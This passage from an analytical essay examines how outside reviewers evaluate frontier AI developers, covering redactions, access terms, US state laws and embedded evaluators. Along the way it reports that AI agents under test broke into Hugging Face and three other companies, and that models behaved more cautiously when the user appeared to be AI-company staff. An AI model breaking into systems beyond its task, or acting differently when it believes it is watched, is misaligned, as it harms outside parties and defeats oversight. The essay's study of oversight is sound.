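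Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had already reported an acceleration of 1.7, close to METR's figure of 1.9. METR's figure is higher because it includes models that Anthropic had not yet released, but the difference is small compared with the confidence interval. The assessment therefore mainly added an outsider's judgement about what was causing the acceleration and whether it would continue. Readers have much less evidence for checking those conclusions. For example, Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks.

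### What METR could tell readers about the cuts

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic could redact anything in it that was not already public. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. At the top of the public version, METR writes that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for those conclusions.

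The statement refers to a table that separates the important evidence METR could discuss from the important evidence it could not. METR says the table and its notes in the text cover every redaction important to its conclusions. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect. METR's companion review of the August risk report also describes the redactions important to its conclusions.

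Without such a statement, readers might dismiss the conclusions as poorly supported, because they would have only the published evidence to judge by. The statement lets them know that there was more evidence, but not which way each piece pointed. Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that it has a stronger case than the one it could publish. This is plausible, but METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several reasonable interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 already accounts for the redacted evidence, so readers who raise the estimate because they assume that evidence is impressive are counting it twice.

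METR conceded that the report does not make its evidence transparent and that the public has to trust METR's judgement more than would be ideal. Two things count in favour of that judgement. According to Mowshowitz, the team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so it was not simply confirming what it already believed. It was also sceptical of the most dramatic numbers it saw, which came from informal Slack polls where Anthropic's staff estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated these estimates as very weak evidence because staff had put little effort into their answers and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company equally.

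METR also gave reasons why 1.9 might be wrong. The index measures tasks that are easy to check, which could exaggerate the real improvement, and progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow. But the pace could also rise further if AI takes over more of the research. Readers can follow this reasoning without the confidential data. The reasoning suggests that METR was careful, but careful reviewers can still misread ambiguous evidence.

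### Anthropic's reason for withholding the evidence

Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of the company's safety work, explained further in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). McCandlish accepted that the company had redacted a lot and that this made METR's work harder to check. But McCandlish said that publishing exactly what was driving the speed-up would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. McCandlish added that the information was commercially sensitive and that the company was still weighing the trade-off.

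This is a better reason for cutting material than most appeals to trade secrecy. If the danger is that AI development is moving too fast, a public account of how to speed it up could cause some of the harm the assessment warns about. But the same cuts protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors. At the time, the company was preparing for what could be the largest stock market flotation ever, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Both motives favour removing the same passages, so readers can't tell how much Anthropic would have cut for safety alone.

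A judge in a classified case can reject an inadequate summary, but nobody had that power here. METR knew what was missing but could not restore it. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but thinks the report was worth having even with them. He endorses a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena the company, which would let members read the full report without publishing it. Less formally, a second independent reviewer could read the same 100 pages and say publicly only whether it agreed.

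### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine how the agents had behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) sets out the terms of the investigation in unusual detail.

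The three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI, in three visits between July 29 and August 16. They had agreed to answer seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and what were they for?
2. What prompts and instructions did the agents have?
3. What did the agents do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason, and how did their reasoning change?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
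6. Did they work together?
7. Did the nature of the test contribute to their behaviour?

OpenAI had asked for the last question. The first six resemble questions in METR's proposal for investigating such incidents, published in July. The agreement excluded three other topics from that proposal: whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would do something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. It also excluded the effectiveness of safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies.

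OpenAI set the review period as June 26 to July 13. It had described related behaviour during training since May, and a compromise of its own infrastructure that continued after July 13, in a conference presentation, but both were out of scope. The public therefore got a detailed account of one episode but no independent finding on whether it was typical. Readers can at least see this limit because Wijk and colleagues published the terms of the review.

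The investigators couldn't query the main model involved. OpenAI told them it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators instead worked from records, including about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning, and spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. The original records are probably more useful than a fresh run for establishing what happened, but they are less useful for establishing why. Nobody could change an instruction and rerun the model to see whether it would still have joined in, which is how Karvonen and colleagues got the right answers in their experiments.

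The investigators first had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they noted gaps in a draft report, OpenAI invited them back and supplied 1,196 transcripts from a broader search, some of which they already had. They then tried to trace 100 randomly chosen agent messages to their transcripts. From this they estimated that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. Publishing a check like this helps readers decide how far to trust findings from records they can't see.

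The analysis had a weakness that more access would not have fixed. The three investigators were independent of OpenAI, but their main tool was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident. The transcripts were so long that the investigators gave much of the reading to AI agents running on Sol, and these agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time.

OpenAI let the evaluators describe the general scope and terms of their work, but could redact any other non-public information. Their private report contained more than 100 extracts of raw reasoning, and OpenAI limited the public version to 30. The evaluators paraphrased some of the others, using curly brackets to show that the words were not the agent's own. In their redaction statement, they say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the cuts noted in the text.

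They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models. They also disclosed that they knew their work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their conclusions, but readers can't tell which passages were affected and have some reason to think the tone may be milder than it would otherwise have been.

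The outside investigators' 91-page report came out on the same day as OpenAI's 37-page account, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The investigators had not seen OpenAI's account before publication, and checking it was outside their remit, so the shared release date did not mean that they endorsed it. One commenter on the LessWrong page for the *Brief independent investigation* criticised OpenAI for demanding extremely restrictive terms and then taking full credit for an independent inquiry, and wanted access and editorial independence like those of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates plane crashes. The complaint about scope seems fair, though OpenAI provided more time and data than it had first agreed to.

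### When a reviewer says the redactions did not matter

The redaction statement in METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, is much more reassuring than the acceleration assessment's. Except where the report notes otherwise, METR found that none of the four participating companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) had removed anything important to METR's conclusions. METR first wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved which non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. The companies had no right to approve the public report, but they received a draft a week before publication as a courtesy, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments.

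In the accompanying explanation, METR says it mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it calls a subjective judgement. Some interesting details that supported its main claims were removed without any note. METR also left out some unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

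Even a clean redaction statement therefore covers only a fairly narrow question. METR was assessing whether AI agents inside these companies could start operating without permission, and how hard they would be to stop. An accurate statement can still be little help to someone who wants to know which of the four companies supervises its agents least well, because that reader may need the details that the companies removed.

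METR also let companies withdraw silently at any time before they approved the use of their information. The list of four participants doesn't reveal whether a fifth had joined and left. Some invented numbers show how this could distort the public record. Suppose that 100 companies agree to a review, and that 30 of the reviews find a serious problem. Twenty of those 30 companies withdraw, as do 10 of the other 70 for harmless reasons, such as a shortage of staff. The share of published reviews that report a serious problem is then

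10 / (10 + 60) = 14%

although the true share is 30%. If every company had announced its participation at the start, readers could see who had dropped out. They would have good reason to ask questions, because 20 of the 30 companies that withdrew, or 67%, had a serious problem. Announcing a review in advance reveals no trade secrets and would remove much of the ambiguity that Dye found in a seller's silence.

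A reader responding to the report argues that the evaluator "needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation". METR's account partly supports this. METR says its need for good working relationships affected its decision to offer the silent exit and how hard it resisted redactions. All four companies took part voluntarily, so the pilot might not have happened without such concessions.

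### Outside results in a developer's own system card

The developer decides how much space outside test results get in a system card and where they appear. For example, the executive summary of Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has only one sentence on METR's findings, in which Anthropic describes them as consistent with its own.

That sentence may well be accurate, but "consistent" covers a wide range of opinions. In March 2026, METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion about Opus 4.6 but called several of the supporting claims weak. A one-sentence summary could truthfully have called those findings consistent too, but it would have left out METR's objections, which were the more useful part of the review.

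This sort of compression is easier to detect when the reviewer publishes its own account, because readers can compare what the reviewer emphasised with what the developer chose to repeat. METR's list of updates includes its own summaries of its pre-release evaluations of GPT-5.6 Sol, in June 2026, and Claude Opus 5.5, in September. The list has no separate entry for Fable 5.1, although METR publishes some of its work elsewhere on its site.

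METR's 2025 evaluation of GPT-5 shows why it helps to have both a developer's system card and the evaluator's own report. OpenAI's system card had a section about the evaluation, and METR published a separate report. In comments on LessWrong, Lucas Sato wrote that METR had redacted details and specific wording of the assurance checklist, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report to OpenAI. Sato said none of these redactions affected METR's conclusions. But the exact wording of an assurance matters to anyone who wants to know what OpenAI had confirmed, since a summary can make a narrow promise about training sound broad. Sato also acknowledged that the system card was clearer than METR's report about which version of GPT-5 METR had tested.

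### The dispute over who may publish

In October 2026, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they were concerned about leaking trade secrets. In a follow-up Reuters story, CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, an unnamed source said the issue is hard to settle because information that a company regards as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to how dangerous its models are. Another source said Anthropic had recently become more open in its negotiations.

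On October 15, Anthropic announced new terms under which it can't veto METR's findings about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, but can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly question a redaction if it doesn't reveal what was removed. METR's acceleration assessment began earlier and is separate from this arrangement. According to Mowshowitz, METR's only recourse in that assessment was to disclose its level of access, that there were redactions, and whether its findings depended on them.

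| METR's work in 2026 | What the company could do before publication | What readers know about the cuts |
|---|---|---|
| *Frontier Risk Report*, May | Withdraw silently; remove its non-public information; no right to approve the report | Nothing else important missing, except where noted |
| Hugging Face incident, August | Remove any non-public information beyond the scope and terms | Nothing else important missing, except where noted |
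| Misalignment review, October | Veto the review or redact any part | No redactions |
| Acceleration assessment, November | Redact any non-public information | Most of the most informative evidence is missing |
| Embedded work under the new terms | Require narrow redactions; no veto over findings on risk | METR may dispute cuts publicly |

The review with the strictest terms in this table was published with nothing removed, while the acceleration assessment lost most of its best evidence, probably because the two teams had seen different material. Jurkovic and colleagues had read only Anthropic's internal risk report, so their review contained little that the company needed to hide. The acceleration team had seen scores for unreleased models and records of how Anthropic trains its models. Deeper access gives reviewers better evidence, but more of it is likely to be secret.

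A veto can affect a review even if the company never uses it, because a reviewer who knows the company can block the whole report has a reason to tone down a serious criticism to save the rest. Jurkovic and colleagues say that they changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's review of their text, and that they expect different terms in future.

Other reviewers have weaker rights than METR. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, and evaluators in the first tier need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in that tier while it reviews the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report. Anthropic has a strong case for redacting the details in that chapter that could help attackers, but this doesn't explain why it also needs the power to block SecureBio's conclusion. Anthropic says it will consider expanding SecureBio's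 rights after the review. Anthropic and OpenAI also choose their own reviewers, which experts quoted by CNA consider a threat to independence.

### Turning access into evidence for everyone else

*In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), published in September by Brookings, a Washington think tank, asks how to make sure that outside evaluations produce useful results now that companies have committed to giving evaluators access. The title describes the acceleration team's work well. The team had 11 weeks and a large body of internal data, yet the public can inspect little of the evidence that persuaded it. The investigators at OpenAI had six days and could not use the main model, but they published numbered questions, sample sizes, a test of whether their data were complete, and quotations from the agents. An outsider can check more of the OpenAI investigators' reasoning, even though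 the acceleration team probably knew much more about its subject.

Proposals for closing this gap mostly concern the reviewer's contract. More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations set out five conditions in an open letter of September 18, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want evaluators who are meaningfully independent and have full editorial control, several evaluating organisations with different expertise, transparency about methods and terms, protection from retaliation, and access equivalent to that of highly privileged employees. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, as well as people from METR, SecureBio and other organisations that would do this work and so have an interest in the terms.

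Editorial control matters most for a summary, because readers can't check misleading wording against the evidence. The reviewer needs to make the final decision on the conclusions and wording, but the company can still take part in the drafting. Its staff can spot factual errors, and Anthropic's comments on the October misalignment review led to clarifications and an improvement in method.

The letter would allow redactions only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety. It would also put a time limit on the process, which would stop a company from delaying an awkward report indefinitely. But the exception for intellectual property probably covers much of what Anthropic removed in November, so a company could meet this condition in full and still leave readers with very little evidence.

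Redactions that expire would go further. The reasons for a speed-up in 2026 may be very useful to competitors now but much less so in two years, when they have found the same methods or moved on to new ones. Publishing the evidence then would be too late for decisions about the current models, but it would let outsiders check how well METR had interpreted the data and judge how far to trust its next summary. Details that could help someone make a weapon may need to stay secret for much longer.

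Having several reviewers would help sooner. The letter asks companies to let evaluators explain publicly how their conclusions differ from one another's and from company employees'. This seems especially useful when the evidence has several reasonable interpretations, as METR said of much of the material Anthropic redacted. If a second team read the same data and estimated the acceleration at 1.3, readers would better understand how uncertain the estimate is without seeing any secrets.

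Information could also leak from each additional team. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its publicly accessible systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. A company could reduce this risk by letting the second team read the material on the company's premises.

Funding disclosures let readers see what a reviewer stands to lose by being critical. The letter rules out payment that depends on the findings and other significant business with the companies. It also calls for funding that will continue after an unflattering result. METR says it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so the $400,000 of credits it used at OpenAI is small by comparison. But donors can't replace the access and free use of models that METR gets from the companies.

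Earlier reports by outside bodies scored no points for disclosing conflicts of interest on the checklist in *Audit Cards*. The report on the Hugging Face incident does much better, covering payment, credits and the wish to stay on good terms with developers. These disclosures took a few sentences and a footnote, and required no permission to publish confidential information.

Even if companies accepted all five conditions, the letter's signatories would want embedded evaluators to supplement other kinds of scrutiny. They also ask for greater public transparency and broader access for independent researchers. A university team with its own access could investigate a question that neither the company nor its reviewers had thought to ask, such as whether the behaviour in the Hugging Face incident was part of a wider pattern.

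## What US laws and company commitments provide for outside reviewers

METR's terms at Anthropic and the six days that investigators spent at OpenAI were both negotiated, because no US law would have required either company to admit them. Binding US rules mostly require developers to publish documents, and promises of outside access are mostly voluntary commitments by companies. From 2028, Illinois will also require an audit, which falls between publishing documents and giving outsiders access.

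### State laws that require a document

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, and a transparency report whenever they release a new frontier model. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and Illinois passed a similar law this summer. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, the three laws have nearly identical definitions, requirements and enforcement, and OpenAI has endorsed them as the basis for a de facto national standard. DLA Piper (2026) also finds them very similar, except that only Illinois requires an audit.

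California's law requires developers only to describe their use of outside reviewers. A developer's framework must cover how it uses third parties to assess risks and safeguards, and its transparency report must summarise the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved. A developer that involved nobody could apparently comply by saying so. A developer that gave a reviewer four days could report only that the reviewer had tested the model, unless a regulator decided that "extent" includes time and access.

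The duty to publish is still useful, because some developers had published nothing about their models' risks before. But it mostly requires what Anthropic and OpenAI were already doing, and a company can put the required summaries in its system card. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the California and New York laws as disclosure rules and the Illinois law as a step towards independent verification.

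### What an Illinois auditor may see

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the audits start a year later (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*). Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must then retain an independent third party for an annual audit (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). The developer chooses the auditor and may pay it, but the payment can't depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier AI safety.

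The auditor checks whether the company complied with the section of the Act on frameworks and reports, which is mainly an audit of conduct. If a company's framework promises a week of biology testing and the company does a week, it has kept its promise, even if a competent tester would have needed a month. However, the same section prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable. An auditor could therefore argue that the audit should cover whether the company had reasonable grounds for saying that a model lacked some dangerous capability. To check that, the auditor would need at least the test records.

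The Act entitles the auditor to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the Act. It doesn't mention querying the model, inspecting its weights or interviewing staff. An auditor might persuade a company that the model counts as one of these materials, but the text more clearly supports a request for documents.

To protect trade secrets or security, the company may also restrict note-taking and copying, require the auditor to read on its premises, and impose confidentiality. Cybergenetics placed some of these restrictions on Pickett's expert, and the New Jersey judges thought its terms would prevent a meaningful review. Illinois has no equivalent of the EU's ban on constraints that materially impede an evaluation, so an auditor who couldn't do the job properly would have to rely on the words "reasonably necessary"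 and on the duty to follow generally accepted auditing standards.

The rules on public disclosure are better. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a high-level summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report. The report must describe any material deviations from the law, the methods used, the kind of information the auditor reviewed and any conflicts of interest. Disclosing conflicts would be an improvement on many earlier outside reports.

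The company makes the redactions and must describe and justify them as far as secrecy allows. It can redact only what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The Act does not entitle the auditor to tell the public that a redaction was unjustified or that a conclusion depended on the redacted material, and the company's confidentiality terms might forbid this. Even the state's attorney general is entitled only to a redacted copy on request. If a company redacted too much, its own staff and the auditor it had paid would be the people most likely to know.

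The Act bars companies from punishing safety employees who report a serious danger or a violation to the state, to federal authorities, or to certain managers and colleagues. The list omits the external auditor, which seems like an oversight. This provision would not protect an employee who told the auditor that a log was missing.

The penalties are small for companies of this size. A first violation costs at most $1 million and each later one at most $3 million, and only the attorney general can sue. A company that only just meets the revenue threshold takes in about $1.4 million a day. Suppose that it sees a 10% chance of being caught leaving something out. The expected fine for a first violation is then at most

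0.10 × $1,000,000 = $100,000

Delaying a profitable model by a few hours could cost a company more than the fine. Bad publicity may be a stronger deterrent, but the fine alone is unlikely to reduce the share of unreported results as sharply as the penalty in the earlier worked example. The Act also requires companies to retain an auditor each year but sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so the first reports might not appear until 2029.

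### A bill to license the reviewers

According to BillTrack50, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would require "very large frontier developers" to undergo ongoing assessments by licensed "independent verification organizations", which would judge whether a company's framework adequately mitigates catastrophic risk. This goes further than the Illinois audit because a verifier could find a framework too weak even if the company had followed it exactly. The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

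Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for this approach, says the bill would license competing verifiers and let the government revoke a licence if a verifier's work proved unreliable. Competition could improve the methods, but it could also reward the most lenient verifier if companies choose and pay their own. Auditors and credit-rating agencies have long had this problem. The threat of losing a licence would help only if the government could tell that a verifier had missed something, which might take a long time with rare catastrophic risks.

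The bill described in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* would require developers to publish documents, including model cards. The requirements would vary with the size of the company.

BillTrack50 says the bill would also override state laws that impose new substantive obligations on risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. If that included the Illinois audit requirement, a developer above the state's $500 million threshold but too small to count as "very large" under the federal bill could have no compulsory outside review. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and records no action since July 23, when the bill was introduced and referred to two House committees. The bill will lapse if it has not passed when this Congress ends in early January.

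### The White House accord and its deadlines

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the accord as voluntary and covering internal controls, audits and board oversight.

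Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes the accord's four layers of oversight. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an independent external auditor or evaluator checks again, and a board committee receives both sets of reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. The accord doesn't create a government-appointed auditor or prescribe a testing method.

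The original accord had no dates. On December 3, after officials met with the accord's signers, the White House announced that by the end of the year each company would have an internal team and an outside auditor to "monitor model safety", according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies are also to announce by then how they will introduce technical controls. They committed to having minimum internal standards for those controls by January 31, 2027, and will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by the same date.

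The auditors may therefore start work a month before the standards they are supposed to check have been written. This could be an advantage if they can influence the standards. Otherwise, a company could write standards it knows it already meets. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) also points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

"Monitor model safety" sounds broader than the task in the original accord, which was to assess whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection systems work as intended. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with a firm that will only read its policies, or by admitting a team that will attack its systems. The auditor's report goes to the board, and none of the dated commitments requires the company to publish it. The accord brings an outside reviewer into each of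 six companies sooner than any state law will, but each company decides what access the reviewer gets and what the public learns from the review.

### Six METR employees at Anthropic

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that the six-member team has company computers, office space and internal tools on a par with those of Anthropic's own risk evaluators. Anthropic staff may share information with the team as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk.

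Anthropic does not give outside evaluators access to customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that the company worries about architecture leaks because the evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it will generally try to share architectural details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. These details can matter for safety. In 2025, METR sought an assurance about hidden computation between visible words, and it would find an assurance like that harder to check for itself without knowing the architecture.

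To protect secrets, Anthropic has also separated the embedded team from METR colleagues who work with the company on other projects, and those colleagues can't see the team's work. This may make it harder for the six evaluators to get a second opinion from the people best placed to give one.

Testing through an employee's account could also affect the results. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reports that the non-profit Transluce varied who the user appeared to be while keeping the task the same. Models' answers tended to be more cautious when the user appeared to work for an AI company. The effects were small on average, but an embedded evaluator who appears to be an employee might see slightly better behaviour than the public does. Evaluators could check for this by repeating some tests from an ordinary account.

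Anthropic compares the scheme to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside the largest banks, but concedes that the parallel is imperfect. The biggest difference is that bank examiners have legal authority and a bank can't ask them to leave, while METR's team is there by agreement. METR's right to publish without a veto is much stronger than an Illinois auditor's, but that right comes from a contract with the company METR is assessing.

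METR is the only evaluator in the top tier of Anthropic's three-tier scheme. CNA reports that evaluators in the middle tier will receive more information than those in the bottom tier and will be able to publish without approval, subject to redactions they can publicly dispute. Anthropic says it is in early talks with several more organisations, including Hugging Face.

Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture raises more doubts. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will red-team models and test their alignment and safeguards. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that these evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's, can observe models during training, and may report incidents. When Anthropic announced the deal in September, the companies were still working out the details.

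Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in the effort over five years, and Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Anthropic accepts that funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Accenture has a separate deal to promote Anthropic's products to businesses, as KPBS's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* points out, and neither company's press release addressed the possible conflict. The researchers' September 18 open letter would exclude an evaluator with other significant commercial business with a developer. It is less clear whether Illinois's Act would, because it does not define "financial interest".

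### OpenAI's promise of similar access

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said the company would give outside evaluators access similar to what Anthropic proposed. OpenAI also said in September that companies and assessors should agree on scope and access before testing and disclose methods and conflicts. It said assessors should control their findings, while companies protect sensitive information. By October 19, OpenAI had not yet presented a plan for embedding evaluators, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. The accord gives OpenAI until the end of December to hire an auditor but does not require the auditor to be embedded.

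The two companies seem to have been less generous in private negotiations than in their public statements. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, which carries a Reuters investigation, cites two people familiar with the talks as saying that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on October 5. Ideas under discussion included having company employees observe the evaluators and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. An observer might prevent leaks but might also make staff less frank.

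Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had previously worked with controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. But it confirmed that it reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports, and that it usually redacted confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions. Reuters had also seen a contract that could bar a firm from publishing confidential information without a company's consent, so what the firm can publish may depend largely on who decides what is confidential.

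| Instrument | What it provides | Who chooses the reviewer | What the public sees | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Documents | Developer, if it uses one | Framework and transparency reports, including the extent of outside evaluation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Documents | Developer, if it uses one | Similar to California | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
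| Illinois, SB 315 | Documents, and a yearly compliance audit with access to unredacted materials | Developer, with no financial interest on either side | Summary of findings and redacted report | Signed; audits from 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act | Documents, and assessments of the largest developers | Government would license competing verifiers | Model cards, among other documents | Referred to House committees |
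| White House accord | Outside audit of internal controls | Company | No duty to publish the audit | Voluntary; auditors due by December 31 |
| Anthropic and METR | Employee-like access, with exceptions | Anthropic | METR's findings, with narrow redactions | Began by October 2026 |
| Anthropic and Accenture | Employee-like access | Anthropic, which pays | Reporting terms unsettled when announced | Announced September 2026 |
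| OpenAI's embedded assessors | Promised access | OpenAI | Findings, without confidential details | No plan presented by mid-October |

### A small field with close ties to the companies

All six signatories need an auditor by the end of December, and there are few candidates. Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, told NPR that a few dozen organisations worldwide do this work, KPBS reports. A team the size of METR's at each company would require 36 people in total. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, wants much larger teams. He argues in Krywko's article that an audit team should match the development team role for role, because auditors can't properly audit work that none of them understands.

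The shortage of time is just as serious. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with GPT-6 Astra before release. SecureBio narrowed its assessment to fit but, according to its disclosure, got four days. AEF-1, the standard behind that disclosure, says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice. More evaluators would not fix this, because the companies control the release date.

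Experts with no connection to the companies are also hard to find. METR takes no payment from AI companies or their employees, but it has disclosed that it works from a research centre that also hosts some AI company staff, and that people on one project had close personal relationships with such staff. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR's disclosures suggest that a purely financial test of independence, like the one in Illinois, is incomplete, but they are not evidence of a biased finding.

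Embedding people could make the problem worse. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, calls it "an absolute recipe for cultural capture", and Chiodo expects auditors who socialise with staff to find them harder to criticise. But Chiodo also says auditors mainly need access to people, and that giving them a million documents is as useless as giving them nothing. Both points seem right. Rotating the embedded staff and having colleagues outside the company review their drafts would probably help, but Anthropic's separation of the METR team makes outside review harder.

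Each additional evaluator is another place from which secrets could leak. METR has already had an access key stolen, though it was for public models only. Giving a team more access increases what a thief could get from its laptops, and the developer has less control over a non-profit's security than over its own. Having evaluators work on company hardware reduces that risk by keeping the material on the company's systems, but it makes it easier for the company to watch the evaluators or cut them off.

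### Access that depends on an invitation

The earlier post *Clarifying METR's auditing role* said METR had no formal evaluation arrangements or access commitments with AI companies, only informal pilots. METR now has a desk at one of them and a contractual right to publish. That is rapid progress, but a company that granted these terms voluntarily can offer worse ones next time, or none. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and that only legal mandates would change this.

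A company can use that power without expelling an evaluator, by leaving it out of the next pre-release test, shortening the test, or choosing a different firm. Publishing the terms in advance, including the notice a company must give before ending access, would make retaliation easier to spot. A statutory right would be safer, although the only US audit right so far, in Illinois, still lets a company change auditors every year.

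*AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) bases its argument for a mandate on this summer's hacking incidents. After OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its own records and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier, after a contractor accidentally connected a test environment to the internet. Nobody had detected the break-ins at the time, so even an honest system card written between the break-ins and the search would have left them out.

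Freedman runs an organisation that promotes the FRONTIER Act, but the facts support part of the argument. Someone with access to the logs and a reason to search them might have found the break-ins sooner, though an outside evaluator might also have missed them, as Anthropic's staff did. The Illinois Act might not have required Anthropic to report them. Its definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or an enormous loss, or a model that deceives its developer to get round its controls. Nothing in Freedman and Hadfield's description of the break-ins clearly meets that definition.

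### The case for the document that everyone can read

Published documents have an advantage over all of these access schemes because they reach every reviewer equally. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against leaving oversight to a handful of entities. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher who studies AI evaluation, told NPR that academics, government agencies and civil society can also act as evaluators. All of them can read a frontier developer's system card, even though most will never be embedded at the company.

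Publication is also the part of the system that the law requires. If Anthropic ended METR's access, SB 53 would still require Anthropic to publish its framework and transparency reports. Someone who cares most about safeguards that will survive a change of management or a price war could reasonably put more effort into strengthening those publication duties than into negotiating access for evaluators.

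But readers get equal access only to what the company decided to write. Readers of the published sentence about Anthropic's 16-person survey could not have discovered the missing reply. State laws do little to change this, because they require summaries of the company's risk assessments and results, not the tests, transcripts or logs behind them.

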